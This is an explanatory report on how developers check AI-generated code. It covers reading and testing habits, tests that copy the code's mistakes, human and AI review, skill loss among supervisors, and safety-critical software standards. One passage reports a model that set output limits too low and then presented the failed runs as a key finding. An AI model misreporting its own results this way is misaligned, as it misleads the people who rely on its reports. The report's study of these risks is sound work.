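Respondents who read carefully reported fewer bad outcomes. Careful reading correlated at −0.53 with how often people had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and at −0.68 with accepting code because it "looks right". (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one.) But both measures in each correlation come from the same questionnaire, and Latif and colleagues concede that some people may just be more conscientious in general. Careful reading also doesn't give full protection,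 since 99% of respondents had accepted code with at least one such bug.

About one in ten developers with up to seven years of programming experience read every line of generated code, compared with about half of more experienced developers. The more experienced groups had only 41 people in total, so the increase may be less sharp than these figures suggest.

Even a careful reader can check only so much code. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes one developer's account of generating about 65,000 lines in five days. After two weeks of review, the developer had still not opened every file.

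Reviewers' attention also declines over the course of a single change. In *First Come First Served* (2022), an experiment from before coding agents, 106 people reviewed a change containing two faults. Of the 56 people shown the file with a mishandled corner case first, 34 found the fault, compared with 18 of the 50 shown it last. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant for the other fault, a missing `break` statement.

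### Running the program

In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 73% of respondents checked generated code by running it and looking at the output, the most common method. Only 27% used unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time.

Scientists who program also rely on running generated code to check it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed written accounts collected from 527 researchers in 2025, each describing one recent task. Running the generated code was mentioned in 53% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. Some researchers may have left out checks they did, and the 53% includes vague statements such as "I tested the suggestion". Even so, automated tests and review by another person seem to have been rare.

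Running generated code quickly exposes a crash or an absurd result. The faults that developers missed in the Bangladeshi study were less obvious. In one case, the two halves of an application no longer used the same format for the data they exchanged. In another, a fix silently disabled the validation of user input, but both programs would have passed a short demonstration.

Checking code by running it also requires someone who can recognise a correct result. The shop's developer can compare a stock figure with the supplier's website, but a scientist often writes a simulation because nobody knows the answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably linked to the checks they described. It was more closely associated with their confidence in the tool and their confidence that they could have done the task alone.

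### Tests that share the code's mistake

A test supplies an input and compares the program's result with an expected one. Assistants get the expected result wrong much more often than the input. In a preliminary study, *Nexus* (2025) examined the faulty tests that a small OpenAI model had written for seven sets of programming problems. In six of the sets, a wrong expected result accounted for about 80 to 91% of the faulty tests.

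A test can expose a fault in the code if the assistant takes the expected result from the requirement, but if it takes the result from the code, the test only confirms what the code already does. Suppose a shop's supplier sends a blank when it doesn't know a stock level, but the assistant assumes that a blank means zero and writes code that marks the product as sold out. When the developer asks for tests, the assistant writes one that sends a blank and expects "sold out". The test passes, and the shop turns away customers for products that may be in stock. Someone who knows what a blank means could spot the mistake by reading the test alone.

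In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how well language models' tests detect faults when the models have already seen the faulty code. They collected faulty solutions that five models had written to standard programming exercises, kept the ones with the least obvious faults, and had the models write tests. The tests detected 25% of the faults when a model saw only the task description, but about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty code as the model's own answer.

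All five models wrote worse tests when they had seen the code. Models that had seen it still did worse even when they reasoned step by step before writing the tests or questioned the tests afterwards. On one set of exercises, even deliberately vague task descriptions led to better tests than the code did.

Line coverage, a common measure of testing, would not have revealed the difference, because each model's tests ran more than 95% of the program's lines on average whether or not the model was given the faulty code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that such figures mislead because a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and still counts as covering it. Older test generators such as EvoSuite have the same weakness, because they are designed on the assumption that the existing code is correct.

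Detection rates would probably be higher in ordinary work, since Konstantinou and colleagues had removed the easy faults and mostly used smaller, cheaper models. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) is also more encouraging. For ten real bugs in a Java library, five models wrote expected results that agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test. But the researchers had written each requirement by hand after comparing the faulty code with its repair, so they knew exactly what it had to specify. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a written description of the intended behaviour also improved the tests, though not enough to make them reliable.

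A developer can act on this by having the assistant write tests from the requirement in a fresh session, before any code exists, but she still has to supply the requirement. If the supplier's documentation explains what a blank means, that page is the independent source for the test, and a person or a tool has to read it.

### Static analysis and human review

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, as Pylint does when it warns about a missing timeout. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that when Google added FindBugs to its review process, developers resolved more than 1,000 of the issues it flagged. Acting on a warning usually takes little understanding. Static analysis tools check the last of 65,000 lines as thoroughly as the first, but they recognise only patterns that someone has described, and code that turns a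 blank into a zero does not look malformed.

A human reviewer can object to code that no tool has a rule for. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Michael Fagan of IBM reported in 1976 that formal inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began. His inspectors met with a trained moderator and used written checklists. Today a colleague typically reads the change alone in a browser, so Fagan's figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what teams now achieve.

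*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews that caught a security fault in Google's Chromium OS project with 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch the fault if the review took longer and if they and the code's author often reviewed each other's work. They were more likely to miss it if the change touched many directories or if they had many reviews. The study recommends balancing review loads to prevent fatigue. The findings are only associations, but they suggest that many large generated changes would make reviewers worse at catching security faults.

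Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with code written by people. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Initial trust was lower for AI in 65% of cases. For human work, 41% said tests of the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, and 28.5% said their own reasoning through the critical cases did. For AI work, 24% chose tests and 55% chose their own reasoning. If part of a change remained uncertain, 44% would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19% for a person's.

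These answers describe caution rather than over-trust. They also show that reviewers rely on the check that requires the most understanding. Of the 158 people who explained why AI changes were harder to approve, 40% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as undocumented constraints.

Reviewers may not act as they say they do. Each pair of questions in the questionnaire named human and AI authorship, which could lead people to contrast the two. Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex.

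Reviewers may also relax over time. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in the first seven months of 2025. Their average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second, while their written comments did not become less specific. Complacency could explain the rise, but so could improvements in the agents or in how colleagues used them. The study did not check whether the approved changes contained faults, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

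### AI review

An AI reviewer reads a change and recommends accepting or rejecting it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that agents had made to Django. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later recheck classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

The best reviewer was Opus 5.5, the largest of the three, at its highest tested effort. It rejected 30 of the 55 wrong changes and only 2 of the 35 correct ones. A review cost 12 cents on average and typically took less than a minute. Ordinary tests had missed all of these faults, so catching more than half of them is useful, but if this reviewer were the only check before release, 45% of them would still get through.

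Some of those 25 acceptances may have been right. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, and no reviewer, human or AI, can reliably enforce an unwritten requirement. Without those 32, too few cases remain to show that more effort catches more faults. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews changes in this way, though their results do little to promote it.

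A second review by the same model is unlikely to add much. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes again, it reached the same verdict every time. Opus also often seemed to recall the official repair from its training data, and in those reviews it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in the others. Perhaps it accepted some wrong changes because they resembled the recalled repair, although the difficulty of the changes could also explain the gap.

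AI can assist a human reviewer instead of replacing one. In a study that Kamalı and colleagues cite, reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones.

### What developers say about trust

Jahan and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. In the survey, 44.5% mostly or completely trusted generated code without modification, and 64.2% selected reduced understanding of generated code as a problem they had experienced. Yet 89.8% said they always or often verified the code before using it.

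These answers are consistent, because someone can expect the code to be right and still check it. How developers check is more worrying, since the most common method was manual review (78%), followed by automated tests (46%) and comparison with documentation (45%). Most of these developers therefore rely on reading the code, which works only as well as their understanding, and nearly two-thirds had seen that understanding decline.

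About 90% of respondents said they verified code themselves, but 63.5% agreed that developers in general may rely on generated code without proper testing. One respondent admitted to pushing code without review because of a deadline. The survey recruited through social media and professional networks, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. It also did not test whether respondents' checks worked. Both this survey and the one by Latif and colleagues come from Bangladesh, and habits may differ elsewhere.

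One respondent to the second survey, whom the researchers describe as experienced, recalled merging a change after only a skim because the model had confidently described its approach and listed the edge cases the code was supposed to handle. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the developer wrote. The summary came from the same model as the code, so it was no more independent than a test written after the code. This is a single recollection, but it is plausible that a confident summary can lead even skilled reviewers to check less carefully.

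*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) distinguishes this kind of automation bias from complacency, in which a person monitoring a system gradually becomes less attentive. A developer can also accept bad code without trusting it. Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build a small application. One accepted output he had doubts about because he had already paid for it, and he planned to fix any bugs later. Better information about the model's reliability would not have changed his mind, since he already suspected a problem.

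Developers may be more likely to over-trust AI when they know little about the code. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a study that recorded developers' brain activity, people who used an agent on the code they knew least reported higher trust in AI, though they were also the least able to notice its mistakes. Perry and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in security tasks, where people with an assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it.

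Developers can misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks with AI but afterwards believed it had made them faster. In a February 2026 update, METR thought newer tools had probably made developers faster, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many developers did not want to work without AI. The earlier misjudgment still matters because most of what is known about how developers check code comes from their own descriptions.

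### More changes, more escaped faults

Better code and weaker checking can combine in an unexpected way. The number of faults that reach users is

escaped faults = changes × fault rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 10% of them are faulty, and its checks catch 70% of the faulty ones. Then 100 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 faulty changes get through each month. The team adopts an agent that halves the fault rate to 5%, and the team's output rises to 300 changes a month. Reviewers have less time for each change, so the share of faulty changes caught drops to 50%, and 300 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 7.5 get through each month.

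A change is now slightly less likely to carry an escaped fault (2.5% instead of 3%), but the people who deal with failures have two and a half times as many to handle. If the team had still caught 70% of faults, 4.5 faults would have escaped, so weaker checking accounts for 3 of the 4.5 extra faults and the larger volume of changes accounts for the other 1.5. To get back to 3 escaped faults, the reviewers would have to catch 80%, about the best rate that Fagan reported for formal inspections.

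An extra check by an AI reviewer could do part of this work. If the reviewer caught 55% of the faults that people missed, as Opus did with faults that tests had missed, the 7.5 missed faults would fall to about 3.4. If it also matched Opus's rate of false alarms, it would reject about 16 of the 285 sound changes. But the AI may tend to miss the same faults that people miss, and the benefit would then be smaller.

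These numbers are invented, and different ones could change the result. If the agent's fault rate were below 2%, the team would release fewer faults than before, even if it caught only half of the agent's faults. The calculation also counts all faults equally, whether they misplace a button or expose every customer's address.

### Whether rare faults are harder to notice

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. A reviewer who has found no faults in the last fifty changes she checked has learned that checking rarely turns one up, so she may read faster and stop sooner. She also gets less practice at recognising faults. Psychologists call this drop in detection the prevalence effect and have studied it in tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage for weapons.

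Reviewers are partly justified in checking less closely when faults are rare. Suppose that 80% of faulty changes contain an odd-looking line, but so do 10% of sound ones. If 10% of all changes are faulty, a change with an odd-looking line has about a 47% chance of being faulty, and a reviewer will probably investigate. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is about 7%. A reviewer who has learned this from experience will let most odd-looking lines pass. This saves her time, but she will miss a larger share of the faults that remain.

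Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether code reviewers miss more faults when faults are rarer. The rise in approvals on GitHub fits the idea but has other explanations, and the experiment on file order varied where faults appeared, not how rare they were. A direct test would plant the same faults in two sets of changes, with one change in two faulty in the first set and one in fifty in the second, and compare how many faults reviewers find. Without such a test, the drop from 70% to 50% in the example remains an assumption.

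### When trust is reasonable

For much generated code, a thorough check takes more time than it saves. Suppose a careful reading takes 20 minutes and catches 70% of faults, 5% of changes are faulty, and a fault in an internal script takes an hour to repair. On average, the reading saves 0.05 × 0.70 × 60 minutes, or about two minutes. If the repair would instead take two eight-hour days, the same reading saves about 34 minutes and is worth doing. By this reasoning, one developer interviewed by Jahan and colleagues was right to give AI more freedom with simple applications.

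Better models strengthen the case, because a lower fault rate reduces the benefit of each check. Automated checks also compare well with the review people provide in practice, when they are often tired. Fatigue does not affect static analysis, and Opus rejected more than half of the wrong changes at about 12 cents a review. Shen and colleagues did not give the same changes to human reviewers, so their study can't show who would have done better. But a reviewer at the end of a long day, with a dozen large changes still waiting, would not be hard to outperform.

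Rahman and colleagues warn that a team could also waste its reviewers' time by always demanding extra checks of AI contributions, whatever evidence comes with them.

Developers usually trust an agent because it has a good record, but that record counts only the faults someone noticed. A missing timeout will probably be noticed eventually, when a program hangs. The blank that became a zero is harder to notice, because customers who see "sold out" shop elsewhere and rarely complain. The agent could repeat that mistake in ten features and still have a clean record.

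## How much understanding developers still need, and ways to keep it

If an agent rarely makes a mistake that anyone notices, a developer may wonder why she should understand its code. She already relies on an operating system, a database and dozens of packages whose code she has never read, and some engineers expect developers to rely on generated code in the same way.

### The case for needing less

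The usual precedent for developers needing to understand less code is the compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. Early programmers wrote those instructions almost directly, but hardly anyone now looks at the ones a compiler produces. If plain English is becoming the next programming language, developers may eventually pay as little attention to Python or Java.

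Some Anthropic staff made this argument in August 2025, when the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). One engineer was glad to have had to learn linked lists, a way of storing data that higher-level languages now handle automatically, but said, "I would rather care about what the code allows me to do". Another advised newcomers to let AI write the code and concentrate on higher-level concepts. Developers would then use their skill to decide what a program should do and how its parts should fit together.

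Assistants can also do more of the checking and repair. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected more than half of the faulty Django changes that ordinary tests had passed. For a benchmark called FrontierCS 2, researchers at Berkeley took the code published with 48 computer science papers, deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution, and gave AI agents five hours to write something better. Few developers could improve such research code by reading it. Opus 5.5 beat the published code on 28 of the 48 papers, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*.

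Developers can also wait to study a feature until somebody needs to understand it. Suppose that understanding a feature takes 20 minutes, whether a developer does it now or a year later with an assistant explaining the code, and that only one feature in ten ever causes trouble. Studying every feature in advance takes 20 minutes per feature, while studying only those that cause trouble averages two. In the survey, 42% of Anthropic's staff already used Claude every day to understand code. One engineer admitted to losing skills but said they "could come back if they ever needed to".

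### Where the compiler comparison breaks down

A compiler translates a precise language according to a specification. The source code defines what the program must do, and the compiler determines only how the processor will do it. Compilers have bugs, and some languages leave odd cases undefined, but developers can usually use the specification to work out whether a mistake is in the compiler or in their own code.

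A prompt leaves much more open. "Show the supplier's stock levels on our website" doesn't specify how long to wait for an answer, what a blank means, or whether to display old figures when the supplier's server is down. If a request leaves ten such decisions open and each has two reasonable answers, 1,024 different programs would satisfy it. That would be true even if the model always wrote the same program, so variation in its output is the lesser problem.

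Programmers who use a compiler keep their source code and recompile it after each change, but those who use an agent usually keep the generated code and discard the conversation. The code is then the only full record of what the agent decided. Short prompts often work because many of those decisions hardly matter, but someone has to recognise the few that do.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a test around this difficulty called *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They graded solutions on both whether the code worked and whether the project could accept it. For example, if a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, a thorough agent should fix both. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. The best model in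 October, Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

According to Cognition, models have become very good at following careful, detailed specifications but still struggle with users' intentions, unstated constraints and the long-term consequences of a change. The company contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, which is to replace part of a software library with a version that gives the same answers and runs at least 5,000 times faster. That task is very hard, but the result is easy to check. FrontierCS 2 also gives agents a clear target, so its results are compatible with Cognition's.

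The 45.5% score averages partial credit on some tasks with zeros on others, so it is not the share of solutions that a maintainer would accept. Cognition also chose how hard to make the test, and Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the previous version. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of that version, says there was not enough information to rate it. Cognition did not publish a human score for comparison. People might not do especially well, since in 80% of the tasks Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project had accepted, partly because Cognition's audits found overlooked cases in the accepted code.

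Still, the comparison with compilers holds best when a developer can say beforehand what would make the result wrong, and can check for it. She doesn't need to read a sorting function's code if she has good tests. The stock feature is different because she may not think of the blank until she sees what the code does with it.

### What a supervisor has to notice

An agent can build exactly what someone asked for even when the request was a mistake. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners. One described an agent's plan that could never have worked because it overlooked a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said some constraints exist only "in someone's head". Knowing about such constraints requires familiarity with the system and the business around it, not great skill in Python.

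Waiting until something goes wrong works only if somebody notices and the delay does little harm. If her agent can't repair a failure, a developer may not need to fix the code herself, because it is often enough to undo the latest change, try another model or call a colleague. But undoing the latest change won't help if the supplier's server has become slower, and a colleague can help only if they understand the system.

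Someone also has to judge the evidence an assistant offers. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

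In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who didn't know about output limits would have had little reason to doubt it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about letting a model decide whether its own code is good enough.

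Epoch's results also support the other side. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement, and two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. Epoch has partly automated one simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Most of the tasks were research rather than software engineering, so the results are better evidence about judgement than about code.

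### Skills that supervision depends on

Anthropic's study describes a "paradox of supervision". Engineers need to supervise Claude to use it well, but supervising it requires the coding skills that heavy use may weaken. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators. One engineer worried less about losing skills for their own sake than about no longer being able to use AI safely for important work.

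Another engineer explained how the loss might happen. Someone who debugs a hard problem alone reads documentation and code that turn out to be irrelevant, but builds up a picture of the whole system along the way. Someone using Claude goes straight to the problem, so they learn less by accident. A third engineer used to look through every setting of a new tool and could recall them in conversation, but now has to ask AI.

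Their colleagues disagreed about how much this matters. One said that testing ideas faster had accelerated learning. Another objected that the idea of "getting rusty" assumes coding will one day go back to how it was. That is a good answer to the worry about writing code by hand, but not to the worry about supervision, because engineers will need to judge code for as long as they are accountable for it.

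The study did not measure anyone's skills. The answers were not anonymous, and people who were enthusiastic about Claude may have been more likely to take part. The study is also more than a year old. Over half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, but Claude now writes nearly all of the company's code. If the engineers were right about what weakens their skills, the effect should now be larger and possible to test for.

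Juniors have a different problem because they have no earlier skills to draw on. One senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew the right answer, because they had learned software engineering "the hard way". If they were starting out today, they would expect to need deliberate effort to keep improving. Another missed answering junior colleagues' questions but thought the juniors now got better answers and learned faster.

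An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) uses the study to argue that the loss of apprenticeship could lead to a shortage of senior engineers later. It compares engineers who supervise AI to police officers with desk jobs, who still need practice at the shooting range. The prediction is plausible because companies have less incentive to pay for training junior engineers when competitors can then hire them.

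### Explanations, first attempts and smaller changes

Several practices might preserve understanding without giving up the assistant. The evidence for them varies a great deal, and some are only proposals.

| Remedy | Kind of evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for explanations | Learning, but people chose for themselves whether to ask | About 5 minutes in a half-hour session |
| Trying first | Fault detection, from people who wrote the whole solution alone | Up to 10 minutes on a small task |
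| Smaller changes | Fault detection, by association only | More rounds of review |
| Questions before merging | Learning, in a course that also introduced AI | Perhaps 5 minutes per change |
| Agents designed to teach | Proposal with a prototype | Not measured |
| Shared planning | Comprehension (no clear effect) and user preference (strong) | About 10 minutes per plan, plus 7 minutes of agent time |
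| Team conventions | Proposal | Time to write them and keep them current |

In the Trio trial, people who asked for explanations scored higher than those who delegated everything. But Felder and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Sources could help people judge when to rely on the AI. A developer who wants to know about `timeout=10` might therefore ask for the relevant page of the documentation and open it to read what the ten seconds measure. An assistant can give a convincing reason for ten seconds that has nothing to do with this supplier.

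Trying first means working on a problem before seeing the assistant's solution. A related method is to have the developer explain the solution back before accepting it. The Java experiment gives a rough idea of the effect of working alone. People found somewhat more of the faults in code they had written alone, but writing it took them ten minutes longer. A short attempt followed by help from an assistant might bring part of the benefit in less time, though Oertel and colleagues did not test that combination.

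Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally solve a problem alone even when they know Claude could handle it. Bainbridge proposed setting aside time for plant operators to do similar practice in every shift, which makes it harder to skip under pressure.

An agent's work is easier to read in smaller changes. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues at first let agents work without a plan and got "a huge changeset that I cannot review". Reviewers of Chromium OS were also more likely to miss a security fault when a change touched many directories. But dividing 3,000 lines into 30 pieces doesn't reduce the reading, and it adds interruptions. Another interviewee said an agent's constant requests for confirmation had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". It probably helps more to divide the work where there is something to decide or test, for instance by finishing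 the request to the supplier before starting on how the website treats blanks.

A team can also ask developers to answer a few questions about a change before merging it into the shared project. For the stock feature, a reviewer might ask what customers will see if the supplier doesn't respond. The introductory course that combined AI with interviews about students' code can't show whether the interviews helped. A model can easily write the questions, as one did for Balepur and colleagues. But developers can also use a model to answer them, so the conversation has to take place in person or on a call.

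If a team makes 300 changes a month, spending five minutes questioning each change's author takes 25 hours. Most teams would presumably do this only for changes that could cause serious damage.

### Agents that teach and plans that people share

In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) propose that the tools should restore some of the accidental learning. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs alongside a coding agent in the developer's editor. For every change, the coding agent records what it changed and why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD compares the concepts involved with a map of what the developer already knows. It can build the initial map from code she wrote herself. If it finds a likely gap, it queues a question for her to answer when she likes. A weak answer leads to a short lesson and then another question.

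In their example, a developer asks Claude Code to fix how a payment system retries failed messages. The agent replaces the fixed interval with a wait that grows after each failure, and adds a random delay so that machines don't all retry at once. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the purpose of the change, detects that she understands part of it, and prepares a lesson on the rest.

Mehra and colleagues, at the consulting company Accenture, have not yet run a user study. They report promising feedback from internal demonstrations, which is evidence of interest but not of learning. The queue avoids interrupting developers, but busy developers can ignore it. SHIELD also relies on the coding agent's account of its reasons. If the agent chose ten seconds only because it usually does, and justified it afterwards, the lesson would teach a reason that played no part in the choice.

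Shared planning deals more directly with the decisions that a prompt leaves open. Many coding agents can already write a plan for the developer to approve before they change any code, but developers don't necessarily read it. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One of the five later calculated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes.

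Felder and colleagues built a tool called Waypoint that organises the plan for review. It separates assumptions backed by evidence the agent found from unsupported ones, lists important decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and attaches a check to each stage. Developers can comment on any part or reject an assumption, and the agent then revises the plan. The team can store every version with the code.

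They tested Waypoint with 16 people, most of whom used coding assistants daily. Each person planned two features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. Participants stopped once they had approved a plan, and the agents then built the features without help.

With Waypoint, people asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 times in the ordinary mode, and they corrected or added required behaviour 15 times instead of 7. One participant decided that deleted bookmarks should stay in the trash for 30 days, a detail the original request had left open. The agents also followed a larger share of traceable requests, 31 of 33 in Waypoint plans compared with 11 of 18 in ordinary ones. The researchers were testing their own tool, and these totals come from different sets of requests, so the comparison is only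 rough.

It is less clear that participants understood more. There was no significant difference in their scores on a three-question quiz answered from memory, or in their ratings of how well they could explain the plan to a colleague. Yet when asked to choose, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding. They also trusted it more and were more willing to let the agent go ahead. A tool that raises confidence without improving understanding could encourage over-trust, but three questions put to 16 people could easily miss a real improvement.

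Reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. The agents then took 21.7 minutes to build the feature instead of 15.0, and the cost rose from $3.29 to $4.15. All 32 finished features passed the researchers' tests, but so did 16 that agents had built without a plan, so the tests showed no benefit from the extra time. However, the tests were limited. One feature built from an ordinary plan passed even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app.

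Team conventions can also help developers understand code without studying every change. Suppose all of the shop's requests to suppliers go through one shared function, which sets the time limits and handles errors. A developer who knows that function can predict what a new feature will do when a supplier's server stops answering, no matter who or what wrote the rest. Cognition grades agents on reusing existing code and following a project's conventions. One of its reasons is that this keeps code understandable, but it did not test whether people understood the code better.

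Since agents often miss unstated rules, the team has to write its conventions down. Some of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed also suggested storing accepted plans with the code and reviewing them line by line. These records might reduce what Storey calls intent debt, because they preserve the reasons for a decision after the conversation with the agent is gone. But the team also has to keep them up to date, because an outdated rule can mislead both people and agents.

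### What to keep, for which role and which risk

The evidence supports only a rough division between what people should know and what they don't need to. Someone who generates a script for a single use needs to recognise a correct result and know which files the script can delete and which data it can expose. Reading the code would rarely be worth the time. People can also reasonably forget function names and argument order, since assistants supply them reliably and a mistake usually stops the program with an error.

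A developer who builds ordinary features should know how her program behaves when it interacts with outside systems. For the stock display, she should know what happens when the supplier's server is slow or sends a blank value, and which documented limits of Requests affect the feature. She can learn this from the documentation, from an explanation whose cited source she opens, or by testing the feature against a server that never responds. She should be able to say what customers will see in each case, even if she didn't write the code.

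The people who keep a system running need a broader understanding of it, including which parts depend on each other, how to trace a failure and how to undo a change safely. Diagnosis probably deserves most of their practice time, because both the Trio trial and the research on pilots suggest that this skill is especially vulnerable. A team can divide the knowledge among its members, but at least two people should understand each part that the business can't do without, in case one is away.

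Code that handles payments, passwords or personal data justifies closer reading and a reviewer with specialist knowledge. Mistakes in such code are often missing checks that nobody thought to ask for, such as the check of the server's name in the JSSE experiment. A reviewer who knows the interface's documented requirements can look for missing checks. A team without such a reviewer could restrict the agent to components that specialists have already approved.

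Junior developers should understand more than their current tasks require if their employer expects them to supervise agents later. They need to write some code themselves, get it wrong and find out why. They can do this most safely on low-risk work, such as internal tools. But teams also have the best reason to delegate that work completely to agents, so juniors will get this practice only if someone deliberately keeps some of the work for them.

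## Generated code in safety-critical software

When a software failure could injure or kill someone, safety standards list the checks a team must carry out and the evidence it must keep. Most of these standards are older than AI coding assistants, and they depend less on who or what wrote the code than on a competent person having checked it.

### How the standards build confidence

Aircraft makers work to the standard DO-178C, carmakers to ISO 26262 and makers of medical devices to IEC 62304. DO-178C is formally optional. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts it as one way of showing compliance, but not the only one (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). A company that chooses it must satisfy every objective for the software's level.

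Safety standards classify software by how much harm a failure could do. DO-178C has five levels, from A for a catastrophic failure to E for one with no effect, as *DesCert* (2022) sets out. ISO 26262, which covers cars, reverses the order. Its Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) run from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). IEC 62304 has three classes, from A for software that cannot cause injury to C for software that could contribute to a death or serious injury.

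Engineers also have to link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, which is called traceability. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the format used by AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier. A comment above a function cites requirement REQ_ENG_001, which is stored in a separate system and limits engine speed to between 800 and 6,000 revolutions a minute. A reviewer can look for both limits in the code, and a tester can try 799 and 6,001. A line with no requirement behind it needs an explanation, since an assistant may well have added something nobody asked for. Engineers are officially required to read this kind of documentation.

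*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) notes that DO-178C requires more verification and more independence at higher levels. Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work.

Higher levels also require tests to cover more of the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a line that applies the brakes if the pedal is down and the car is moving, one test is enough to run the statement, two cover both outcomes, and MC/DC needs three.

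*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 software methods in ISO 26262 and explains that they are meant to make development rigorous enough to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Nobody can test a car in every situation it will meet, so the standard relies partly on how the software was built. This works only if the developers did what their records show.

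### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers have long used tools to write and check safety-critical software, and these tools can be wrong. Tool qualification is the evidence a standard requires before people may rely on a tool's output without fully checking it.

In DO-178C, the first thing to settle is whether the tool eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires. If it doesn't, it needs no qualification. If it does, the next point is whether anyone verifies the output. Pothon, in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that a tool needs no qualification when people verify its output as the standard describes. Only a tool that fails both tests falls under one of three criteria:

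- Criterion 1 covers a tool that could put an error into the aircraft's software, such as a code generator.
- Criterion 2 covers a checking tool that could miss an error and whose results also justify skipping other work. A team might use a proof tool and then leave out some of the tests.
- Criterion 3 covers a checking tool that could miss an error but replaces only the check it performs. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* gives the example of a program that compares source code with a coding standard.

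The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), and TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
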